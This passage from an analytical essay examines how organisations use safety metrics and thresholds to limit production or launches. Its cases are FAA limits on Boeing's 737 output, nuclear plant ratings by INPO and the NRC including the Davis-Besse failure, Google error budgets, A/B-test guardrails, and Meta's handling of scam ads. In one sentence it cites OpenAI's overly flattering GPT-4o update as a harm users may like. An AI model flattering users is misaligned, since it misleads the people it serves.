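Like the NTSB, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA. In an October 2024 audit, it concluded that the agency's processes for identifying and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective, and made 16 recommendations. The auditors found weaknesses in how the FAA checked that Boeing and its suppliers were building parts to the approved design. The effectiveness of a production limit depends on these inspections, and the FAA had missed the repeated failures that led to the accident.

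The cap does avoid one weakness of the earlier oversight. Under ordinary inspections, the FAA had to find a problem and then press Boeing to fix it while production continued. With the cap, Boeing cannot increase production until the FAA agrees, so delay costs Boeing money and gives it a reason to produce evidence.

The FAA has its own reasons to welcome more deliveries, since airlines are waiting for planes and Boeing is one of the country's largest exporters. The agency also relies on Boeing employees to do some of its certification work, and in 2025 it gave the company back limited authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual planes to fly. In a 2024 survey, a growing percentage of the employees with such delegated duties told Boeing they could perform them without interference. Boeing presents this as progress, but it implies that some still felt pressure. Without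 the indicator values, outsiders can't judge whether the increases to 42 and 47 were cautious or generous.

Boeing has not rushed to use the higher limit. In June 2026 it was still testing 47 a month and was cautious about going to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. Corry, however, reported a long-term target of 63 and a study of rates up to 70. Ortberg later said output was taking longer to stabilize at 47 because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Problems in Boeing's own manufacturing were again limiting production more than the FAA was. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* gives the company's next goal.

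Boeing is also preparing another 737 assembly line, the North Line. In November 2026 the company cleared one regulatory hurdle but still had to complete an FAA audit before the line could start deliveries and speed up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

One of the six indicators appeared to worsen as Boeing raised production. In March 2026 the company said it had cut unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory by 75% since March 2024. By late July, two months after the increase to 47 a month, its safety page put the reduction since March 2024 at 50%. If Boeing calculated both figures the same way, unfinished work had doubled, from a quarter of its March 2024 level to half. Boeing may have changed the calculation, and the indicator could still have been within its control limit. But if it keeps worsening, the request to build 52 a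 month will be a much harder test of whether the indicators limit production than the first two increases were.

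## Nuclear power: peer ratings and regulatory thresholds

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate the industry's plants. INPO, which plant operators fund, gives each plant a confidential score. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also rates plants. It publishes colour-coded results and uses a table to decide how to respond to them.

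Safety ratings have failed in two ways in the nuclear industry, despite its reputation for taking them seriously. At the Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s, managers didn't act on bad ratings. At Davis-Besse, where workers found a hole in the reactor's lid in 2002, the regulator had wrongly given the plant good ratings.

### How INPO rates a plant

About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people from INPO and rival utilities visits each plant, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They watch maintenance and operations, put the control-room crew through simulator exercises, and compare what they see with standards that INPO writes with the industry's help. These standards often go beyond the NRC's rules. The next team checks whether the plant has fixed the problems.

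INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). It has raised its standards over the years, and the number of plants rated 1 or 2 has stayed about the same. Raising the standards helps the rating keep the variation that non-financial metrics often lose with use.

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. It relies mainly on the industry's chief executives. Each one hears their plant's rating privately at the end of an evaluation. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, also describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's latest ratings by name. An executive with a weak plant had to sit among people whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident.

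If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to its board and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance. Even without a suspension, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, sees the evaluations, because its members have told INPO to share them. NEIL looks for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant, so a bad evaluation can threaten the plant's insurance as well as embarrass its managers.

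### Peach Bottom

Rees's main example of INPO's pressure is Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. A year later they gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low," then sent another letter because management had been so defensive. The rating improved to 4 in late 1986.

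In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Employees and contractors told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one time when everyone there was asleep. In its next evaluation, INPO moved the plant back to a 5.

INPO had identified the problem early, but the plant ran for almost 15 months after Everett learned of the first rating of 5. It closed because of reports from six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. INPO had been taking its concerns to the executives who, in Pate's view, were responsible for the trouble.

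INPO then bypassed them and went to the board. Pate briefed a board committee in August 1987. In the January letter, INPO told the board that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs while apparently holding nobody at headquarters accountable. Pate provided copies for every director and asked the company to send others to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to senior NRC officials. Everett and Austin both left the company that year.

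In his covering letter, Austin said that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but he also accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management and reported that the company had hired 29 people from outside. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved by itself, because the plant had already been closed for nine months when Pate wrote to the board, and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. INPO's pressure on the board seems to have changed who ran the company, but its ratings hadn't stopped an unsafe plant from operating.

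### Colours and thresholds at the regulator

The NRC introduced its current Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. The process uses findings by NRC inspectors and performance indicators that the plants report. The NRC gives each finding and indicator a colour. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that green means acceptable performance with very little effect on safety, while white, yellow and red mean increasingly serious problems.

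One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of the reactor:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran

For most of the programme's history, the line between green and white has been a rate of 3.0. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours would score 2.6 (green) with three scrams and 3.5 (white) with four. With a white result, the plant moves from the first of the table's five categories to the second, and the NRC sends inspectors to check whether the company has found the cause. A yellow result, or several white ones in the same area of safety, can move the plant further down.

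Good results on other indicators can't offset the white one, though they could in a weighted bonus. The plant's managers also know in advance roughly what will follow a bad result. But a threshold on scrams gives managers a reason to keep the plant running when it should stop, if it is one scram short of the threshold.

UCS (2011), a review by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, treats the Palo Verde plant in Arizona as an example of the rating system at its best. The ratings gave early warnings of a decline, and the owner could have acted on them sooner. The warnings multiplied until the owner reversed the decline.

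For 2025 the NRC put 90 of the 95 U.S. reactors in the top category, where they receive only the standard inspections, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). It put the other five in the second category and none in the lower three, the last of which requires a reactor to shut down. The industry may be running its reactors well, but the scale barely distinguishes among them when about 95% are in the top category.

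### Commercial pressure and safety

Safety and output have improved together. According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical American plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic scrams a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic scrams. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

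INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC also supervised the plants throughout these years. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, said the utilities' own teams deserve most of it.

There is better evidence on whether commercial pressure harms safety. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. The new owners had to sell power at market prices rather than the officially approved prices that regulated utilities had charged, so some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

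Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change at other plants over the same period. If, to use invented numbers, incidents fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sale would be the difference between the two falls, a reduction of two incidents a year. This excludes improvements that all plants shared, such as better equipment.

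Using several safety measures, Hausman found that safety improved after the plants were sold and that they also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman concluded more cautiously that safety had not got worse and may have improved.

Hausman's explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor that is shut down has no power to sell. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, safety and output help each other, at least for incidents that stop the plant.

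Consolidation could also be a cause, alongside competition. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10% rise in operating performance. By the time they wrote, three companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity, and owners with many reactors may just have been better at running them. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later tried to replicate the safety study and raised several issues, which Hausman addressed in *Comment* (2019).

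The result is still good evidence against the simple view that profit-seeking owners let safety decline. But the NRC and INPO still supervised these owners, so the study can't show what they would have done without that supervision. It also couldn't easily detect a change in the risk of a very rare accident, for the same reason that Transocean's injury rate couldn't.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. It wasn't designed to hold the pressure, and it was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would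 probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

From the start of the new system in 2000 until that discovery, the NRC rated the plant green on everything. GAO lists the signs the NRC missed. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had once been about 0.06 gallons a minute. After a repair in 1999, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, well under the legal limit of 1 gallon. Boric acid clogged the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, and staff cleaned them 28 times in two and a half years. Rust appeared in the air filters.

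A plant where the leak has quadrupled can meet a limit of 1 gallon a minute, just as one that has always leaked a little can. The new system also restricted inspectors' reports to problems of more than minor significance, and they left the leak out because it was within the limit.

The plant's own metrics had similar faults. FirstEnergy, the owner, explained them to regulators at a meeting in August 2002, which the NRC transcribed. Staff filed many reports about the acid and the leaks but classed them as less serious than they were. The plant's indicator of how well it dealt with problems was based on reports classed as more serious, so it missed these.

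Another safety metric, the plant's target for limiting workers' exposure to radiation, made it harder to clean the lid because the work used up some of the allowed exposure. The investigators agreed that the target had become a reason for leaving jobs unfinished. In 2000 workers spent about 280 hours trying to clean the lid, but they stopped with acid still on it, partly because it was time to put the lid back.

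FirstEnergy's pay for managers also favoured production. Until the mid-1990s, safety counted about equally at every level of management. By the end of the decade, top managers' bonuses depended more on production, while those of lower-level staff still depended mostly on safety. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), by FENOC, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plant, states that the scheme rewarded "production more than safety at senior levels."

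The investigators, who drew on more than 120 interviews, found no link between the bonuses and the decisions about the lid. Lew Myers, the subsidiary's chief operating officer, said the bonus scheme had not affected his behaviour. People are poor judges of their own motives, and the company was investigating itself, but the timing gives the finding some support. The investigators dated management's focus on production to the mid-1990s, before the bonuses changed, so the new bonuses may have reflected the company's priorities more than they caused them.

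The NRC also had a chance to find the damage earlier. After another plant discovered cracked tubes, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31. Senior officials overrode the staff and agreed to let the reactor run until February 16, six weeks before the planned refuelling, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

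GAO found that the NRC had no written guidance for such a decision and took more than a year to explain its reasons. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, yet still above the level the agency generally accepted. The agency had the authority to shut down the plant and an estimate that supported doing so, but it treated the shutdown date as negotiable.

FirstEnergy also withheld information from the NRC during this debate, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million for doing so. The two-year shutdown cost the company about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling. Maintaining the lid would have cost much less, but this became obvious only after the damage.

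INPO responded with recommendations that every American plant adopted, including a case study of the incident for all nuclear managers. GAO urged the NRC to find better ways to spot decline early and to write guidance on when to shut a plant. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations.

### Fewer inspections from 2026

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest changes to the oversight process since it began. Together with earlier and proposed changes, they cut standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cites the industry's improved performance, better technology, a 2024 law and an executive order. NRC staff say in a paper that oversight will remain effective.

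The NRC will cut security inspections by about 50%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop running the mock attacks that test a plant's guards and will instead watch the plants run them.

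Two of the changes concern weaknesses that Davis-Besse exposed. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the decision to revise the test of whether a problem is more than minor, the same kind of screen that kept the leak out of inspection reports. The NRC is also scaling back its team inspections of how plants find and fix their own problems. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) shows the team shrinking from four people to two and the scope from four areas to one. The commissioners did insist on an inspection every three years, rather than only in response to trouble.

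Spending less time on plants that perform well makes sense, and the changes give the inspectors based at each plant more freedom to choose what to look at. One NRC commissioner who voted for the changes still warned that "the devil will be in the details." But the good ratings depend partly on the inspections. GAO found that the NRC inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. Fewer inspections made it less likely that anyone would discover the rating was wrong.

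### Secrecy and shared liability

INPO and its members keep INPO's ratings and reports confidential, although INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site. This secrecy lets engineers from a rival company write bluntly about a plant, and lets the plant's managers admit faults, without expecting the report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

But confidentiality also means that people living near a plant can't respond to a bad rating, and neither can most investors, though investor pressure seems to have reduced injuries in American mines. INPO's board consists of executives from the utilities it judges. At Peach Bottom, only a few people knew of the first 5 rating, and several of them didn't want to hear it.

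Outsiders have occasionally been able to compare INPO's ratings with the NRC's. The campaign group Public Citizen published such a comparison in the 1990s. The NRC replied that specific findings could appear inconsistent because the two kinds of report differed in scope and detail, but that its overall view of Davis-Besse substantially agreed with INPO's. Such agreement is weaker evidence of safety if both bodies can overlook the same problem.

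The industry's arrangements also depend on the companies' unusual shared interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all reactor owners may have to pay extra premiums if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers. The NRC reviewed this system for Congress in 2021. A serious accident anywhere could also turn the public and the government against every plant. This is what Rees meant by calling the companies hostages of each other, and INPO says it is why utilities agreed to be judged by their peers.

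For INPO's first two decades, most utilities sold electricity at regulated prices and didn't compete for customers, so they could also share their safety problems fairly freely. INPO says the sharing continued after competition arrived. Companies that would gain customers from a rival's accident would have much less reason to spend weeks inspecting that rival's equipment and telling its chief executive what was wrong.

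## Stopping rules in software companies

The NRC sets the thresholds that nuclear plants have to meet, but software companies often set their own. At Google, a service that has failed too often is supposed to get no new features until it recovers. At Spotify, a team is supposed to test a product change on users before launching it and show that it does little harm to certain metrics. No outside body enforces these rules, so their effect depends on whether the company follows them when doing so is expensive.

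### Google's error budget

*Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) lists new releases among the main causes of outages at Google. Google judges developers largely on how fast they release features, but the site reliability engineers, who keep services running, have reason to resist changes. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, such teams usually reach an informal compromise, which may only reflect who negotiates better.

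Google's alternative is to agree on a number beforehand. A service-level objective is a target for how reliable a service should be, such as 99.9%. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target leaves room for. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is

43,200 × (100% − 99.9%) = 43.2 minutes

A team whose service has been down for 30 minutes has 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime left and can keep releasing features. Google mostly counts failed requests instead of minutes, because its services rarely fail everywhere at once. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail up to 1,000 of them.

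Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires three groups to agree on a reliability target. Product managers must agree that missing the target is bad enough to justify spending engineers' time on it. Developers must agree to reduce risk once the error budget runs out. Reliability engineers must agree that they can defend the target without exhausting themselves. Google warns that the target will be just another reported figure unless the company also commits in writing to using the error budget in its decisions.

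*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a commitment for an imaginary mobile game. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for top-priority bugs, until the service is back within its objective. During the halt, developers must work on reliability if their own code caused the failures. If a company-wide network problem caused them, developers may keep building features but not release them. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority task to fix the cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

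Under this rule, a single 50-minute outage could stop feature releases for a month, because on a rolling 30-day count the service stays over budget until the outage is 30 days old. Hilton and colleagues concede that this "may not be acceptable". Changes also pile up if developers keep writing features during a freeze, and Google has seen a run of failures after freezes end.

They therefore suggest milder steps, such as raising reliability work from 5% to 50% while the service is below its target. They also describe a "silver bullet", which gives product managers a very limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze. The company should treat each use as a failure and investigate why it happened. Each override therefore requires extra work and leaves a record, unlike the overrides at the retail bank.

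Companies can also avoid the freeze less visibly, by changing the target. If the parties can't agree to enforce the policy when the budget runs out, Google has them renegotiate it. It also recommends loosening a target if customers remain happy when the service misses it. This is sensible for reliability, since customers notice when a service is down. It would be a poor rule for harms that customers don't notice or that fall on somebody else.

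### Evidence that teams obey

GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, publishes the rules its teams work under. Its *Engineering Error Budgets* allows each team's features 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A team that exceeds this must put reliability ahead of new features but can keep releasing them. After three consecutive months over budget, the company "may" add restrictions.

A team can also ask for an exception to pursue a significant business goal, provided the site's reliability isn't directly affected. A product director and a senior infrastructure manager both have to approve it. One team had a temporary target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure, and GitLab published the business reason and a review date of April 30, 2026. The rule is much less strict than Google's example, though outsiders can see who has an exception and why.

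Surveys provide limited evidence about actual freezes. In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) surveyed 572 industry professionals for a joint project of Google and the publisher O'Reilly. Of the 46% who used service-level objectives, 90% took some action after missing one. Most of that action was internal, which could mean anything from a meeting to a freeze. Only 12% reviewed their objectives after overspending an error budget, which suggests few teams respond to a miss by immediately loosening the target.

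In *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, Eric Mustin reports a gloomier account from about a dozen people, mostly senior engineers and managers. Their most common complaint was that product managers didn't care about the objectives their company had adopted. Objectives fared better at companies whose contracts promised customers a certain level of service. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but the exception makes sense because missing a contractual target can directly cost the company money.

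Even without such a contract, outages often cost money. Google's advertising business can translate failed requests into lost revenue, and Google gives a simplified example of a service that earns $1 million. Raising its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in

$1,000,000 × 0.09% = $900

so the improvement is worth making if it costs less than $900. By the same reasoning, Google gave YouTube a lower target than its business products after buying it in 2006, because developing features quickly mattered more there. Reliability and revenue mostly pull in the same direction, at least up to the target. As with Boeing's factory indicators, compliance is therefore weak evidence about harms that cost the company nothing.

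An error budget can also fail to count serious harm to a company's own users. Google contrasts a contacts app that fails to load some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In Google's *Example SLO Document*, request metrics count only server errors as failures, so the missing pictures could use up the budget, while a page that loaded the wrong person's contacts without a server error would count as a success. Google says it would be appropriate to take the whole service down to stop such a leak, but unplanned downtime would count against the budget.

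### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

An error budget responds to failures that have already reached users. Companies also try to catch harm before a full launch with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version of a product and others the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck probably comes from the change.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rules they developed at Spotify. A success metric is one the team hopes to improve, such as minutes of music played. A guardrail metric is one the change must not worsen by more than a set margin. For example, a team might accept a fall of up to 1% in minutes of podcasts played.

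A team can look for a statistically significant fall in the guardrail metric and launch if there isn't one, but a small test rarely finds anything significant. A non-inferiority test instead allows the team to launch only if the data rule out a fall larger than the margin. The invented results below show how much the two checks can differ. The confidence interval is the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, and the margin is a 1% fall.

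| | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | "No significant harm found" | "Harm is below the margin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | −1.5% | −4.5% to +1.5% | Pass | Fail |
| Large test | −0.3% | −0.5% to −0.1% | Fail | Pass |

The small test passes the first check because its interval includes zero, even though the best estimate is a fall larger than the team would accept. A team that wanted to launch regardless could improve its chances of passing by testing on fewer people.

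Spotify's full rule would probably stop both changes. It requires at least one success metric to improve significantly and every guardrail metric to pass a non-inferiority test, and it rejects any change that significantly worsens a metric. Schultzberg and colleagues include this last condition partly because experimenters choose the non-inferiority margin and may make it too generous. Small permitted losses can also add up. Twenty launches that each reduce a metric by 0.5% would together reduce it by almost 10%, even though each is within a 1% margin.

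### Five guardrails at once

A stricter test has a cost, because it will sometimes block a harmless change. The power of a non-inferiority test is the chance that it clears a change that really has no effect on the metric, and 80% is a common choice. With five guardrails that vary independently, the chance that a harmless change passes all of them is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

With ten guardrails, the chance that a harmless change passes all of them is below 11%. A team that carefully added protections would find most of its harmless changes blocked, and might conclude that guardrails don't work.

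Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of a wrongful block among the guardrails. If the whole set should clear a harmless change at least 80% of the time, the remaining 20% is shared among five tests, so each needs a power of

1 − 0.20 ÷ 5 = 96%

With 96% power for each test, all five guardrails would clear a harmless change about 82% of the time. If the team must also show an improvement in a success metric, it divides the 20% false negative rate by six instead of five, and each test needs 96.7% power. For a standard test at the 5% significance level, going from 80% to 96% power takes about 1.9 times as many users. The significance level needs no adjustment for guardrails, because a harmful change must pass all of them.

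A harmless change is least likely to pass every guardrail when the metrics are independent. When Schultzberg and colleagues simulated five guardrails that were almost perfectly correlated, a harmless change passed all of them 77% of the time without any correction. Real metrics probably fall between these extremes.

The margin affects the number of users needed even more, because halving it roughly quadruples that number. Even large tests can be inconclusive. *PEETS* (2026) reports a two-week test of ways to sell add-on products, in which about 20,400 users a day saw each of seven versions. The researchers had set a margin of 0.10 points for any rise in cancellations, and the results couldn't rule out a larger rise.

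Schultzberg and colleagues say experimenters hesitate to include some guardrail metrics because the test would need too many users. If decision-makers look at those metrics anyway, leaving them out of the test only makes the risk harder to control. Otherwise, the metrics are excluded from the decision before anyone has seen a bad result.

### What happens after a warning

Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, write from Meta that most testing platforms still use the weaker check for "neutral" launches, such as moving code to a new system, which aren't meant to affect users. Teams often give up on non-inferiority tests because of the sample sizes. The Meta researchers propose calculating an expected loss instead:

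expected loss = chance that the change does harm × average harm if it does

A limit on expected loss makes a noisy test harder to pass. If the estimated change is exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A standard error of 1% gives an expected loss of 0.4%, and one of 3% gives 1.2%. With a limit of 1%, the company would block the launch in the second case until the team had collected more data.

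That limit matched all 17 past decisions by an expert committee, which had blocked three launches. But Alcain and colleagues chose the limit to fit those decisions. When they set it without the case being predicted, it caught two of the three blocked launches. They also warn that teams may keep revising a change until one version passes by luck, so metrics can decline even though every launch passed its test.

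Many companies have a person review a change that fails a guardrail instead of blocking it automatically. At Airbnb, the system flagged about 25 experiments a month for review and the company stopped about five, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). The other 20 or so may have been false alarms, acceptable trade-offs or harmful changes that a team persuaded reviewers to allow. Airbnb also requires a minimum precision, so a team can't pass the guardrail just by running a small test. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run tests of a recommendation system. Severe deterioration blocks a change automatically, while moderate warnings go to human reviewers.

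A guardrail can protect revenue as well as safety. Airbnb's strictest check flags any statistically significant fall, however small. It is meant for especially sensitive metrics, and InfoQ gives revenue as the example. A company that applied such a check to revenue for every change could block safety improvements that lower revenue. Meta has limited how much revenue some of its enforcement work could cost.

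### Harms that a two-week test misses

Suppose a change doubles the risk of a serious harm from 1 in 100,000 users to 2 in 100,000. A test with 100,000 users in each group would produce, on average, one case with the old version and two with the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the company would need roughly 1.9 million users in each group. Yet if it launched the change to 100 million people, about 1,000 more would suffer the harm. The problem is the same as with blowouts and Transocean's injury rate, although a software company with enough users can run a bigger test.

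Harm can also appear later than gains in usage. A feature that keeps people online late at night may raise usage within days and affect their health or schoolwork months later. Users may also like a change that is bad for them, as happened with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. A company can keep a random group on the old version for several months to look for slower effects, but by then most users already have the new one.

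Harm to people who don't use the product is the hardest to see, because an A/B test compares users with one another. If a change helps fraudsters find victims outside the product, neither group's metrics will include the losses. The test can also understate harm to users, since someone with the new version may send more abusive messages to people who still have the old one. Complaints then rise in both groups, the difference between them shrinks, and the change may pass its guardrail.

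## Meta: integrity work and the cost of enforcement

An A/B test of a new advertising tool would probably not detect the harm scams cause. When someone clicks on a Facebook advertisement and loses their savings on a fraudulent website, Facebook records a click and a payment from the advertiser. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has integrity teams to measure and reduce such harm. Most other companies call this work trust and safety. Two sets of leaked documents, made public in 2021 and 2025, show how much influence these teams had when acting on their figures would have reduced Meta's engagement or revenue.

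### What integrity teams measure

For posts that break its rules, Meta's main safety metric is prevalence:

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ views of all content

Reviewers estimate the prevalence of hate speech by checking a random sample of views. Meta counts views because a hateful post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees. In the spring of 2021, Facebook put the prevalence at 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000.

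Facebook also published its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its own systems found before any user complained. For hate speech this was about 97%. But in October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, by employees' estimates, the automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Both figures can be right. If a site has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 40, of which its systems found 39, the proactive rate is 97.5% and 960 posts are still up. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, replied that prevalence was the better measure and had fallen by almost half in under a year.

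Integrity staff can build detection systems, propose changes to the feed and test them. In the cases that became public in 2021, they couldn't launch a major change without persuading executives who were also responsible for engagement, meaning how often people like, comment, share and come back.

### The 2018 ranking change

The 2021 documents came from Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, who copied them before leaving. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used them in the *Wall Street Journal* that September to reconstruct how Facebook had changed its news feed in January 2018 to favour posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions". An internal points system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

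Take two invented posts and ignore those adjustments. One gets 200 likes and scores 200. The other gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments:

20 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 420

The post that started an argument scores more than twice as much. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A political party in Poland told the company that the new ranking had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

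Facebook had presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, warned that people would spend less time on the site. He also told investors that earlier changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. So the company did sometimes accept less usage. But comments and original posts had been declining, and the documents suggest that the change was partly meant to reverse this.

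One of several fixes integrity staff proposed was to stop giving extra credit to posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. Tests on political and health posts had reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Engagement became the guardrail metric when staff proposed extending the change. Zuckerberg was open to testing but didn't want to launch it if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions, according to an employee's notes of the meeting.

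The trade-off may have been smaller than executives feared. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook gradually reduced the points for an angry reaction, setting them to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity level didn't change.

### Staff cuts at Meta and Twitter

The second set of documents mostly concerns scam advertising and covers roughly the four years to 2025. The documents came from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. Horwitz and Engen Tham reported on them for Reuters in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes republished after giving them an award.

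In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience. Managers told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams upset advertisers and public figures, which threatened revenue. Meta then laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that managers restricted how much the safety staff could use. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company had since greatly expanded the staff working on scam ads.

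Twitter made deeper cuts after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published the company's own figures on the changes. By May 2023, Twitter had cut its trust-and-safety staff worldwide by 30%, including a reduction in engineers from 279 to 55. It was typically responding 20% more slowly to reports of hateful tweets and 75% more slowly to reports about private messages.

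Musk said in July 2023 that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Many advertisers disliked appearing beside hateful posts, although Musk's own behaviour also drove some away. Scam ads put less of this financial pressure on a platform, because the scammers are paying customers.

### The 10.1% estimate

In late 2024 Meta's staff estimated that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned goods and other prohibited things. According to another document, Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

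Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate ads. Stone said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. Meta had made the estimate to check that its planned spending on integrity was justified, Stone also said, and had gone ahead with that spending.

Other evidence suggests the problem was serious even if 10.1% is too high. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. A British regulator linked Meta's platforms to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, Reuters reported.

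In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan for what they called a moderate approach. They then settled on reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Many companies don't set dated targets like these. However, the share can fall while the dollar amount stays the same if total revenue grows. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, and the last column below assumes that it grows by 20% a year and that each target share applies to the whole year.

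| Year | Estimate or target | Revenue from prohibited ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 7.3% | $14.4 billion |
| 2026 | 6.0% | $14.2 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% | $16.5 billion |

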